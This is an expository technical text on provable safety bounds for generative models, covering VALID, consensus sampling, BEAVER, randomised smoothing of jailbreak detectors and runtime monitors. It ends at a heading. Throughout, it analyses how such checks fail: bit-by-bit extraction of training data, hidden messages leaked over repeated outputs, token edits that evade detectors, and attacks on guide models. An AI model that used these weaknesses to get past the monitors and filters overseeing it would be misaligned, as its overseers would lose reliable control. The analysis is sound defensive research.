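Murray's hybrid bound and the committee in Yao and colleagues' protocol both compare two runs of the same network, so any difference between the runs is an error. Comparing two different models can also be useful, for example when a post office wants to bound the probability that its chatbot for parcel questions explains how to commit tax fraud. If a second model almost never gives such explanations, and the chatbot is never much more likely than the second model to produce any particular text, then the chatbot rarely gives them either.

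### Max divergence and KL divergence

Let P(y) be the probability that the chatbot answers a given prompt with the text y, and let Q(y) be the same probability for the second model, the reference. The ratio P(y)/Q(y) is a likelihood ratio, and its base-2 logarithm is a number of bits. The max divergence is the largest such logarithm over all the texts that P can produce:

Δmax(P‖Q) = max over y of log₂(P(y)/Q(y)).

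If the max divergence is at most k bits, then P(y) ≤ 2ᵏ · Q(y) for every text y. Now let E be any set of texts, such as all explanations of tax fraud. Adding up the inequality over the texts in E gives

P(E) ≤ 2ᵏ · Q(E).

The inequality holds for every set, so nobody has to list or recognise the texts in E. If Q(E) is one in a million and k is 1, the probability that the chatbot explains tax fraud in a reply is at most two in a million. The ratio does not determine Q(E), the reference model's own risk, which needs a separate bound, as the error of the float64 run did.

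The better-known Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes the average of the same logarithm over the outputs of P, instead of the maximum:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log₂(P(y)/Q(y)).

KL divergence is an average, so it can be small even when a few ratios are very large. Suppose Q(E) is again one in a million, but P gives E a probability of 6.8% and otherwise behaves like Q. For texts in E, the logarithm is log₂(0.068/0.000001), or about 16 bits. For all other texts it is about −0.1 bits, because P makes them slightly less likely. The average is 0.068 × 16.05 − 0.932 × 0.10, or about 1 bit. One bit of KL divergence therefore allows the bad output in about 7% of replies, roughly 34,000 times the rate that one bit of max divergence allows.

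Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, prove a bound for KL divergence under an extra condition. If the logarithm stays within a fraction ε of its average for all but a share δ of the outputs, then

P(E) ≤ 2^((1+ε)k) · Q(E) + δ.

The extra condition doesn't help in the example. The logarithm is 16 times its average in 6.8% of outputs, so either δ is at least 6.8% or ε is at least 15, and both choices give a bound of about 7%.

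### Near access-freeness

Vyas and colleagues wanted to limit how often a generative model reproduces copyrighted works from its training data. For each protected work C, they compare the model with a "safe" model trained without C. A model is *k-near access-free* if its divergence from the safe model is at most k bits for every prompt and every protected work. With max divergence, the model's probability of producing something substantially similar to C is at most 2ᵏ times the safe model's. A model trained without a given poem would reproduce it only by chance, and this chance usually shrinks exponentially with the poem's length.

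Training a safe model for each work would be far too expensive. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data in half and train one model on each half, q₁ and q₂. If each work appears in only one half, at least one of the two models has never seen it. They then combine the models by taking the smaller of the two probabilities for each text:

p(y) = min{q₁(y), q₂(y)} / Z.

Z is the sum of all the minimums, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The minimum never exceeds q₁(y) or q₂(y), so the max divergence of p from either model is at most log₂(1/Z).

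In one example, q₁ outputs a poem C₁ half the time and q₂ outputs a different poem C₂ half the time. The rest of the time, both draw from a shared distribution that contains neither poem. The minimum of the two models' probabilities is zero for both poems and half the shared distribution's probability for everything else, so Z is 1/2. The combined model never outputs either poem, and its max divergence from each model is 1 bit.

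Drawing long texts directly from this combined model is difficult, so Vyas and colleagues also give a rejection-sampling algorithm, CP-k. It draws a text y from any model p, such as one trained on all the data, and computes log₂(p(y)/q(y)) for each safe model q. It releases y if none of the results exceeds k, and otherwise draws again.

Measuring the ratio on a single text can't show its maximum over all texts, but CP-k doesn't need to know this maximum for p, because it withholds every text whose log ratio exceeds k bits. If a fraction ν of the draws from p pass, CP-k releases each passing text y with probability p(y)/ν, so the max divergence is at most k + log₂(1/ν). Rejecting half of the draws, for example, adds only 1 bit to the bound.

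Vyas and colleagues tested CP-k on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10 plus many copies of two extra images, which made up about 2% of the data. With k = 500, the algorithm rejected 3.5% of the draws, and none of 2,000 released images resembled the two extra ones. They estimate that a safe model would produce any particular image with a probability of around 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, so even with a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰, the probability of an exact copy would be below 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰. This estimate does not extend to the many possible near copies.

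They also applied the minimum rule, one token at a time, to two language models with 350 million parameters each. The bound on the max divergence averaged 0.228 bits per token, and the combined model predicted text slightly better than either original. Over 100 tokens, the bound comes to about 23 bits, while a typical passage of that length has probability around 2⁻³²⁰. But 0.228 is an average over ordinary text. A prompt that makes one of the models recite a memorised passage could produce a much larger divergence, which is what a copyright holder would worry about.

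### Copying within the definition

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) gives two constructions showing that near access-freeness does not prevent verbatim copying. The first uses the minimum rule with an unusual training method, which trains an ordinary model and also builds an index linking a description of each work's ideas to the work's full text. Copyright protects the text but not the ideas. If a prompt matches a description in the index, the model returns the stored work. Otherwise it answers as the ordinary model would.

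Suppose a poem is in the first half of the data and a user's prompt describes its ideas. Model q₁ returns the poem with probability 1. Model q₂ has no entry for the poem, so it behaves like an ordinary model and gives the poem a probability of, say, 2⁻³⁰⁰. The minimum is 2⁻³⁰⁰ for the poem and zero for every other text, so Z is also 2⁻³⁰⁰. After dividing by Z, the combined model outputs the poem with probability 1.

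This doesn't contradict the theorem of Vyas and colleagues. On this prompt the max divergence is 300 bits, so the bound is 2³⁰⁰ × 2⁻³⁰⁰ = 1, which is vacuous. The minimum rule gives some value of k for every prompt but does not limit its size. With CP-k and a fixed k of 20, every draw of the poem would fail the test, and the algorithm might never finish, as Cohen notes. A runtime check can avoid running forever by refusing after a set number of attempts, so the first construction is not a serious problem for a check with a fixed k.

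Cohen's second construction works for any fixed k above zero. For example, suppose the safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin toss, 0 or 1, so its answers don't depend on the training data. Another model answers the prompt "bit 57" with the 57th bit of its training data. It gives the correct bit a probability of 1, while the safe model gives it 1/2, so the max divergence is 1 bit. A user who asks for each bit in turn recovers the whole dataset.

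A smaller k slows this down but does not prevent it. With k = 0.1, the model can give the correct bit a probability of about 53.6%, and the user can repeat each question about a thousand times and take the majority answer. Cohen proves that the number of questions grows only polynomially with the length of the data and with 1/k.

The inequality covers one reply at a time. Over n replies, the allowed divergence is nk bits, so after a thousand one-bit answers the bound is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ = 1. A service could keep a running total for each user and stop answering once the total reaches a limit, but it would have to prevent users from opening new accounts.

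Both constructions use models built to store and return their training data. They prove that the definition is not sufficient, but they give little evidence about how often models with ordinary training would copy. Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may be useful in many natural settings. His own definition compares what a user produces over a whole interaction, which may include many prompts, with what the same user would have produced using a model trained without the work.

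### VALID

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, adapt rejection sampling to keep a chatbot on its subject. Their method, VALID, uses a capable general model L and a small "guide" model G, trained from scratch only on texts about the permitted subject. For a prompt x, it works as follows:

1. Draw a reply y from L and count its tokens, N.
2. Compute log₂(L(y|x)/G(y)), where L(y|x) is the probability of y given the prompt and G(y) is its probability with no prompt.
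3. If the result is at most kN, release y. Otherwise draw again.
4. After T failed attempts, refuse to answer.

Let M(y|x) be the probability that the whole system returns y. Emde and colleagues prove that for every prompt x and every reply y,

M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y).

The proof has two cases. If y fails the test for this prompt, the system never returns it, so M(y|x) is zero. If y passes, then L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y). Each attempt produces y with probability at most L(y|x), since the system may already have stopped. There are at most T attempts, so M(y|x) ≤ T · L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y).

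The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side, so no choice of prompt can raise the bound. The guide must not see the prompt, because the bound would then contain G(y|x), which an attacker could raise by writing "repeat after me" followed by the forbidden text. Near access-freeness has this weakness because its safe model sees the prompt and will copy text that the prompt contains. Vyas and colleagues consider that acceptable for copyright, since the user already has the text, but it would not be acceptable for a chatbot that must never give certain replies.

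The proof also requires L(y|x) to be the actual probability that the software draws y. If the software always picks the most likely token, for example, its reply to a given prompt has probability 1, however small the product of the model's token probabilities is. A check that used this product would then release replies it should refuse.

### A ten-token example

Emde and colleagues illustrate the test with one reply on the permitted subject and one off it. The general model gives every token in both replies a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token 0.05 in the first reply but only 0.01 in the second. With ten tokens, k = 2 and T = 1, the figures are:

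| | On the subject | Off the subject |
|---|---|---|
| L(y\|x) | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| G(y) | about 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Logarithm of the ratio | 10 bits | 33 bits |
| Limit, kN | 20 bits | 20 bits |
| Result for this prompt | released | rejected |
| Bound for any prompt | about 10⁻⁷ | about 10⁻¹⁴ |

The bound for the off-subject reply is 2²⁰ × 10⁻²⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴. The true probability with this prompt is zero, because the test rejects the reply. The bound matters for other prompts, where L might give the reply a lower probability and the test might accept it.

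To get the system to return a rejected reply, an attacker therefore has to find a prompt that makes L *less* likely to produce that reply. Emde and colleagues give the example of the reply "The cow drinks milk". A prompt that tells L to repeat this sentence makes the ratio very high, so the test may reject the reply. The reply may pass if the prompt is the vaguer question "Which animal drinks milk?", but only because L is unlikely to give it.

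The limit grows with N because the ratio does. With these figures, a fixed limit of 20 bits would make the test reject on-subject replies of more than 20 tokens and accept off-subject replies of up to six. The growing limit fixes this, but at k = 2 it makes the bound vacuous for long replies whose tokens the guide gives an average probability above 1/4, because the bound is then a number above 1 raised to the power N. A vacuous bound is harmless for permitted replies, but a forbidden reply would have no useful certificate.

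### Certificates and refusals

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. For the medical system, L was Llama-3-8B, which has about eight billion parameters, and G had 184 million. Questions on other subjects, such as geography, were the forbidden material.

The value of k was first chosen so that the test refused 10% of the permitted texts in each collection, a false alarm rate of 10%. At this setting, 95% of the off-subject texts in each of the three collections had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰. In the medical collection, the median bound was about 10²⁴ times smaller than the probability L assigned to the same text on an ordinary prompt.

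Accepting weaker bounds can reduce false alarms. In the medical collection, the test best separated permitted from forbidden texts at k = 5.35, where it refused 99% of forbidden texts and 1% of permitted ones. At this k, the median improvement over L fell from a factor of 10²⁴ to 10¹⁹.

They also looked for a single number ε that bounds every forbidden text in the test collection. This is much harder to keep small, since one text with a weak bound determines the result. For the medical system, ε = 10⁻⁵ required the refusal of 15% of permitted answers. On PubMedQA, a benchmark of medical research questions, they counted an answer only if L chose correctly and the test let the correct written answer through:

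| Certificate | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| ε = 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| ε = 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

These figures are for T = 1. More attempts make a permitted question more likely to be answered, and the bound grows only in proportion to T.

The test can also miss replies that are wrong in context. Emde and colleagues describe a tax chatbot for which "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about tax reports. Because the guide does not take the prompt as input, the same answer may pass when a user asks how often to take a shower. To prevent this, they suggest training L to repeat the subject in its reply. The guide also can't reliably distinguish good medical advice from bad, since both resemble its training texts, so VALID can keep a chatbot on the subject of medicine without making its advice safe.

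### Does "once per year" follow?

Emde and colleagues consider a service that handles 10 requests per second and can tolerate one reply from a forbidden set per year. They recommend a certificate with ε of about 10⁻⁹. The service handles about 315 million requests a year, so a reply with probability at most 10⁻⁹ would appear at most about 0.3 times a year on average, even if every user tried to obtain it.

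However, this calculation holds only for one particular string, because ε bounds the probability of each forbidden reply separately. If the forbidden set contains 1,000 replies that each have a probability of 10⁻⁹, the service could return one of them about 315 times a year. For a set of that size, the operator would need an ε of about 3 × 10⁻¹², or could add up the individual bounds. A smaller ε also means more refusals, and the medical system had already lost more than a third of its benchmark score at an ε of 10⁻¹⁰.

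Forbidden content can also usually be worded in many ways. Suppose the ten-token reply with a bound of 10⁻¹⁴ explains a tax fraud, and each of its tokens has four interchangeable versions. If all of the roughly one million wordings have the same bound, the bounds add up to about 10⁻⁸ per request, or three to four replies a year, compared with about one in 300,000 years for a single wording.

For all forbidden texts of N tokens, a set we can call F, adding up the bounds gives

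M(F|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(F).

This has the same form as the inequality for near access-freeness, but the factor grows exponentially with the length of the text. At k = 2 and 100 tokens, it is about 10⁶⁰. To limit the total to 10⁻⁹, an operator would have to show that the guide produces forbidden texts of this length with a probability below about 10⁻⁶⁹, which no amount of sampling could show.

Emde and colleagues define their certificate by the worst member of the forbidden set because, as they acknowledge, the sum over the whole set is intractable. They estimate the worst member from a finite collection of texts, so a forbidden text outside the collection may have a higher bound. VALID's refusal rates suggest that it does not often give forbidden replies, but those rates are averages over test texts and not bounds on what an attacker can achieve.

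An attacker can also look for forbidden texts to which the guide G assigns too high a probability, since G is itself a learned model. Emde and colleagues consider a prompt that makes L begin its reply with odd characters to try to make G's estimates unreliable. The bound still holds for the resulting text but may be weak. They think such an attack would be difficult, because the attacker sees only whether a reply passed and G was never trained on instructions for building a bomb.

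### Consensus sampling

A bound on a whole set of harmful outputs is possible if several models are available and enough of them are safe. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) considers harms that nobody can find by inspecting the output, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking image. The model that hid the message, however, gives that image a much higher probability than other models do.

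Their algorithm takes n models and a number s, the number of models assumed to be safe. It does not need to know which ones they are. In each round, it picks a model at random, draws an output y from it and computes the probability that each of the n models gives to y. It accepts y with probability

(average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all n probabilities).

If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it abstains.

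Suppose there are three models, two of them safe. If they give an output probabilities in the ratio 2 : 3 : 4, the algorithm accepts it with probability 2.5/3, or 83%. If the ratio is 2 : 3 : 4,000,000, the algorithm accepts it with probability of about two in a million. The third model can make the output come up often as a candidate, but the algorithm will almost always reject it because the other two models give it a much lower probability.

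Kalai and colleagues prove that for every set U of unsafe outputs, the probability that the algorithm returns an output in U is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. In one round, the probability of drawing an output y is the average of the n models' probabilities for y. Multiplying this by the acceptance probability gives the average of the s smallest of those probabilities, which can't exceed the average over the s safest models, whichever they are. Summing over U shows that the risk in one round is at most the safest models' average risk, so the risk over R rounds is at most R times that.

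The max divergence of the returned outputs from the average of the safe models is at most log₂ R bits, or 2 bits for R = 4, regardless of output length. The bound therefore covers all the wordings of a tax fraud at once, which VALID's certificate does not.

In exchange, the user must assume that s models are safe on the given prompt, because every model sees it. Kalai and colleagues consider this more plausible for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) than for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). To defeat the algorithm with a backdoor, an attacker would have to plant the same trigger in more than n − s models. Some jailbreaks already work on many models, so fewer than s models may be safe on those prompts.

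### When safe models disagree

Let Z be the probability that one round accepts an output. The algorithm abstains with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ, so a low Z can make it abstain too often to be useful but doesn't make it unsafe. To bound Z from below, Kalai and colleagues need two further assumptions. The safe models must be in the majority, since otherwise the unsafe models could give every output a probability of zero and force the algorithm to abstain. The safe models must also overlap. For two models, the overlap is the sum over all outputs of the smaller of their probabilities.

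With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, Z is at least 0.1 and the probability of abstaining is at most 0.9ᴿ. Ten rounds therefore guarantee an answer only 65% of the time. Guaranteeing an answer 99% of the time takes 44 rounds, and the risk may then be 44 times that of the safe models. That increase may be acceptable if the safe models' risk is one in a billion, but not if it is one in a thousand.

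An overlap of 0.2 may be optimistic for long texts. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between language models can shrink exponentially as the output gets longer, even if all the models are harmless. Two good models may prefer different phrasings. The method is better suited to short or tightly specified answers, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula.

The algorithm was tested on images from Janus-Pro-7B, an openly available model. Two of the three sources were ordinary copies of the model, and the other hid a 20-digit card number in each image. The algorithm never returned an image with a hidden number in 30 trials at any setting, whereas picking a source at random would have returned one a third of the time.

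The overlap in this test was as large as possible, because the two safe sources were the same model. The third source gave its own image a probability of 1 and every other image a probability of zero. In this case Z is almost exactly 1/2, so the abstention rate should halve with each extra round:

| Rounds, R | Predicted abstention | Measured abstention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 37% |
| 2 | 25% | 23% |
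| 3 | 12.5% | 10% |
| 4 | 6% | 0% |

With only 30 prompts, these differences could easily be due to chance. The test is a good check of the calculation, but it can't show how often the algorithm would abstain with models from different developers.

Repeated use weakens the guarantee here too. Kalai and colleagues prove that one output can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits of a secret, which is 2.3 bits for R = 4. The card number takes up 67 bits, so the bound does not rule out an attacker collecting all of it from about 29 outputs.

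### Answering instead of abstaining

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, a version of consensus sampling that always returns an output. It runs the same R rounds but keeps each rejected output along with its acceptance probability. If every round fails, it enters a "trace phase" and shortlists the s outputs with the highest acceptance probabilities, or all R if R is smaller than s. It scores each shortlisted output by adding up the n − s largest probabilities that the models gave it, then returns the output with the highest score.

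The risk bound then has an additional term:

risk ≤ R · (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)ᴿ · ρ.

Here ρ is the probability that the trace phase returns something unsafe. The additional term need not be negligible, although *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* treats it as such because Z is above zero and R can grow. A positive Z can be very small, and the paper's main safety claim limits R to at most the number of models. With three models, three rounds and Z = 0.1, the factor (1 − Z)ᴿ is 0.73, so the bound is almost vacuous unless ρ is small.

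ρ is not always small, either. Suppose two safe models are identical and a third always returns the same harmful text, as in the image test. With R = 4, consensus sampling abstains in about 6% of cases and almost never returns the harmful text. In those cases, Reliable Consensus Sampling chooses among the four rejected outputs, each of which has a two-thirds chance of being the harmful text. If at least three of them are, the harmful text makes the shortlist of two and is then chosen, because the third model gives it a probability of 1. This happens in about 59% of trace phases, so the system returns the harmful text in about 3.7% of all cases.

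*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* reports better safety and usefulness than consensus sampling in its experiments. Its method always answers, which may suit a service where a missing answer causes problems. But the trace phase runs only after the models fail to agree, so its outputs lack the evidence of safety that agreement provided. The paper also proposes removing models that gave high probabilities to outputs later found to be unsafe. This requires someone to recognise unsafe outputs, which is impossible for the hidden messages that consensus sampling was designed to stop.

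## Bounds that hold with a stated probability

VALID and consensus sampling limit the probability of a harmful reply, and these limits are certain if their assumptions hold. Other bounds rest on a limited number of observations, so bad luck in those observations can make the bound wrong. When a developer reports a harm rate "below 0.3%, with 95% confidence", the 95% limits the chance of such bad luck to 5%. That chance may concern which replies were sampled, when a monitor looked, which inputs arrived, or which theory describes the world. Which of these it concerns matters most when there is an attacker, who can choose the input but not the model's random draws.

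### Counting harmful replies

Suppose the post office sends its chatbot the same prompt 1,000 times and none of the replies is harmful. If each reply is harmful with probability p, the probability of this clean result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. At p = 0.3% that is about 5%, and for larger p it is smaller still. The post office can therefore report an upper bound of 0.3% with 95% confidence. For n clean replies, the bound is

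1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

This is the simplest case of the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. If x of n replies are harmful, the upper bound is the rate at which x or fewer harmful replies would occur with 5% probability, and the lower bound is the rate at which x or more would. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a model's replies to a single prompt. It computes both bounds together and allows a 2.5% error for each, so 1,000 clean replies give a slightly higher upper bound of 0.37%.

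The 95% describes the test, not the chatbot. If many testers repeated the whole procedure, at least 95% of them would report an upper bound at or above the true rate. This holds for any model, however it works inside, but the replies must be independent and the tester must fix n in advance. The result also applies only to the prompt and settings in the test. In one example, Nazeri and colleagues found no harmful replies at a temperature of 0.7 and four at a temperature of 1.0, with the same model and the same prompt. (Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens.)

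Showing that harmful replies are very rare takes a very large sample. A tester would need about three billion clean replies to one prompt to show a rate below 10⁻⁹, the level that Emde and colleagues recommend for a chatbot. The lower bound stays at zero however many clean replies the tester collects, since a model that never gives a harmful reply would produce the same result.

### Searching for harmful replies

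Nazeri and colleagues get a lower bound above zero by searching for harmful replies instead of waiting for them to appear in random samples. They treat the possible replies as a tree in which each branch adds a token and has a known probability. When the search reaches a harmful reply, it adds that reply's probability to a running total. Different paths lead to different replies, so the total can't exceed the true probability of harm. The bound holds without a confidence level because the probabilities are exact, apart from rounding.

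To pick promising branches from an enormous tree, the search compares the model's internal activity on a partial reply with its activity on known harmful and harmless replies, then weights the result by the partial reply's probability. If this score is a poor guide, the search finds less harm, but the bound stays sound.

In the published comparisons, each method could generate 1,000 tokens. Sampling produced no harmful outputs, so its lower bounds were all zero and its upper bounds were between about 4% and 28%. The search produced lower bounds of up to about one in a million. At low temperatures some were below 10⁻³⁰, and a few were zero.

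A lower bound of 10⁻³⁰ proves only that harm is possible, which is true of almost any language model that samples its tokens at random. The bound becomes useful when it exceeds the highest rate of harm the operator will accept. It also depends on how harm is judged, which in several of these tests was by checking for a short list of words. Under that check, a refusal that contained a listed word would count as harmful.

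### Exact bounds from both sides

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) point out in *BEAVER* that Nazeri and colleagues' method bounds harm from one side only, so it can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. BEAVER explores the same kind of tree but keeps three totals: the probability of acceptable replies, the probability of violations and the probability of replies it has not yet resolved. The chance of an acceptable reply is at least the first total and at most the first plus the third.

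Suppose the chatbot must not reveal a customer's address. It starts its reply with "Sorry" with probability 0.6, "Sure" with probability 0.3, and something else with probability 0.1. After "Sorry" it stops 90% of the time, and after "Sure" it gives an address half the time.

| Step | Acceptable | Violating | Unresolved | Bounds on an acceptable reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the first tokens | 0 | 0 | 1 | [0, 1] |
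| Continue from "Sorry" | 0.54 | 0 | 0.46 | [0.54, 1] |
| Continue from "Sure" | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.31 | [0.54, 0.85] |

If the post office requires at least 90% of replies to be acceptable, three runs of the model are enough to prove that this prompt fails. BEAVER always continues from the most probable unresolved text. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order can resolve every text above a given probability in fewer runs.

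The BEAVER evaluation covered five open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and used 300 prompts for each of three tasks. A prompt counted as risky if a model's replies to it were acceptable less than 90% of the time. On the toxicity task, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a verifier that sampled whole replies and added up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones.

This comparison leaves out the Clopper–Pearson bound, the natural alternative for a user who accepts a small chance of error. The limit of 2,500 runs per prompt is enough to generate 78 replies of 32 tokens. Thirteen toxic replies among them would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that more than 10% of replies are toxic. For the model Gemma-3-12B, BEAVER's bounds put the average toxic share at over two thirds, so ordinary sampling would also have shown that most of those prompts exceed 10%.

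Sampling has a much larger advantage when harm is rare. BEAVER counts all unresolved probability as possible harm. For Qwen3-4B on the toxicity task, its bounds put the average toxic share between 9% and 32%. A thousand samples with no harmful output would give an upper bound of 0.3%, with a 5% risk of error. BEAVER's certainty is therefore most useful for proving that a prompt is risky, or for short replies where a few texts have nearly all the probability.

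BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt, even though Wadhwa and colleagues limited replies to between 16 and 32 tokens, and the number of texts to explore grows quickly with length. They intend it for use before release by people with access to the model's token probabilities. Its guarantee covers only a temperature of 1. BEAVER also defines a violation by the judge's verdict, and for toxicity the judge was a learned classifier.

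### Randomised smoothing

Sampling can also support a claim about untested inputs. Randomised smoothing runs a network on many randomly altered copies of an input and averages the results. A small change to the input can't change the average much, because it changes the distribution of the copies only slightly. Researchers first used the method on images, adding random noise to the pixels.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, apply it to detectors that flag harmful prompts. In one version, each copy hides every token independently with a probability of 10%. Suppose an attacker replaces d tokens of a harmful prompt to get it past the detector. With probability 0.1ᵈ, a copy hides all the replaced tokens, and it then looks exactly like a copy of the original. If the detector flagged a share s of the original's copies, it must still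 flag at least

s − (1 − 0.1ᵈ)

of the altered prompt's copies. The bound assumes the worst about every copy that shows a replaced token, so it holds for any detector.

The smoothed detector raises an alarm if the share of flagged copies is at least 0.000046, or about one in 22,000. To certify that it will still catch the prompt after d replacements, Chen and colleagues need a lower bound on s, which they compute with the Clopper–Pearson method at 99% confidence. The last column shows how many copies certification takes in the best case, when the detector flags every one.

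| Tokens replaced | Share of the original's copies that the detector must flag | Copies needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.005% | 44 |
| 2 | 99.005% | 461 |
| 3 | 99.905% | 4,825 |
| 4 | 99.995% | about 85,000 |

Five replacements would require a share above 100%, so no number of copies is enough. Chen and colleagues used a million copies per prompt. Over 50 harmful requests, a detector built on GPT-4o had an average certified distance of 2.00 tokens, and a version that replaced tokens at random instead of hiding them averaged 2.02.

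Two tokens is a significant change to such short requests. By Chen and colleagues' annotation, changing about three well-chosen tokens removes the harmful meaning from a typical request, and a detector should not have to flag what is left. The more serious restriction is that the certificate covers only replacements, not insertions or deletions.

The low threshold also makes false alarms more likely. At 0.000046, a harmless prompt raises an alarm if the detector wrongly flags one copy in 22,000. But with a threshold of 0.1, certifying even one replacement would require the detector to flag every possible copy, which cannot be proved from a finite sample. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using harmless prompts but did not measure the false alarm rate on separate ones.

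The certificate applies to the exact average over all possible copies, but a running system has to estimate that average. If an attack pushes the share of flagged copies down to the threshold, the system needs about 100,000 copies to have a 99% chance of seeing even one flagged copy. A service that ran only 100 copies of each prompt would usually miss such an attack, despite the certificate.

Hiding more tokens allows larger certified distances but leaves the network less of the prompt to read. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, measured the effect on accuracy for a version of Llama-3-8B that they trained to read incomplete prompts. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, it scored 67.9% when it saw 70% of the prompt's tokens, 56.1% when it saw 30% and 34.2% when it saw 10%. Their certificates used 100,000 copies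 of each input and took about 450 GPU-hours in total.

The reported certified distances don't follow from the proof. Let ρ be the share of copies that contain none of the changed tokens. The theorem requires the winning verdict to lead the other by more than 1 − 2ρ, but the proof only covers leads of more than 2 − 2ρ. When copies keep 70% of the tokens, a single changed token appears in 70% of them. A detector that reacts to this token would change its majority verdict, so a method that works for any detector can't certify a single change. When copies keep 10% of the tokens, the corrected condition allows at most six changed tokens.

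### One time or all times

Both uses of the Clopper–Pearson bound assume a fixed number of samples and a single calculation, but a runtime monitor calculates bounds repeatedly. Suppose the post office tests its chatbot on 1,000 fresh replies every day and publishes a 95% upper bound each evening. Each bound has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, which allows an average of about 18 wrong bounds a year.

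A bound can be valid at each time separately or at all times together:

- *Pointwise:* for every time t, the probability that the bound fails at t is at most δ.
- *Uniform:* the probability that the bound fails at any time at all is at most δ.

A pointwise bound is enough for someone who decides in advance to check the monitor only on a fixed date, such as 1 March. An operator who reacts to the first alarm, whenever it comes, needs a uniform bound, because a pointwise monitor that runs for long enough will almost certainly raise a false alarm.

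The post office can get a uniform guarantee for the year by dividing the 5% equally among the 365 days. After 1,000 clean replies, the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 0.9%. This method is acceptable for a daily test but less attractive for a robot that takes ten measurements per second. Equal division is also impossible if nobody knows when monitoring will end.

### Alarms that stay valid

In October 2026, two groups published a better method for networks used to certify the safety of moving systems. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, consider a function B that assigns a number to every state of a system, such as the position and speed of a drone in a warehouse. If B is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and on average does not rise from one step to the next, then a drone that starts where B is 0.02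 has at most a 2% chance of ever entering an unsafe state.

When B is a neural network trained on simulated flights, the condition about its average may fail in the real warehouse. A monitor can't check this condition from one step, since B may rise by chance. (With a reliable model of the drone's motion, it could verify the condition directly.) Cao and colleagues' monitor instead bets against the certificate. It starts with a wealth of 1 and, at each step, chooses a stake λ before it sees the next state. Its wealth is then multiplied by

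1 + λ · (the change in B).

If the certificate is valid, the change in B is zero or negative on average, so no choice of stakes can make the monitor's expected wealth grow. If the stakes are also small enough to keep the wealth from becoming negative, Ville's inequality limits the probability that it *ever* reaches 1/α to α. To see why, suppose the monitor stops betting as soon as it has 20. Its expected wealth is still at most 1, so it can reach 20 with a probability of at most 1 in 20. An alarm at 20 therefore has a false alarm probability of at most 5% over the whole flight, however long it lasts and however often someone checks the wealth.

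*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a wider class of certificates, including those that guarantee a system will eventually reach a target. In its example, a robot moves 0.01 towards its target at each step or, with probability 1/4, slips back by the same amount. The certificate is the distance to the target, which should shrink by 0.005 per step on average. The monitor scores each forward step as −1/4 and each slip as +3/4, so the expected score is zero if the certificate is right.

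With a stake of 0.5, a forward step multiplies the monitor's wealth by 0.875 and a slip multiplies it by 1.375. If the robot reaches a hill that raises the slip probability to 1/2, the monitor's wealth typically grows by about 10% per step, so it rises from 1 to 20 in about 32 steps.

But the robot may first walk on level ground for a long time. There the expected wealth stays constant because of rare runs with very high wealth, while the typical wealth shrinks by about 2% per step. After 600 level steps, the monitor would typically have about five millionths of its starting wealth and would need about 165 steps on the hill to raise the alarm. Giacobbe and colleagues therefore let the monitor open new betting accounts as it runs and add up their wealth. Some of their strategies also give more weight to recent observations or to those from nearby states.

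The absence of an alarm is inconclusive, because the guarantee limits false alarms but not missed detections. Even a monitor that always stakes zero, and so never raises an alarm, satisfies it. Giacobbe and colleagues say they can test detection only by experiment, and no monitor of this kind can gather evidence about states that the robot doesn't visit.

An alarm is evidence that the certificate no longer fits the system. Cao and colleagues stress that it does not predict that the system will become unsafe. For example, the drone may have drifted into a draughty but harmless corner. The drone may also enter an unsafe state before the monitor has enough evidence to raise an alarm, or by chance while the certificate is valid.

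The false alarm limit applies to one episode, such as a flight. With α = 5% and 100 flights a day, there could still be up to five false alarms a day on average, even with a valid certificate. For flights of known length, the method also lets the operator vary the alarm threshold over time. A higher threshold early on keeps the guarantee, while a lower one detects problems sooner but allows more false alarms. On a robot controlled by a large learned model, evaluating B and running the monitors took only 0.43 milliseconds per step.

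### Averages over inputs

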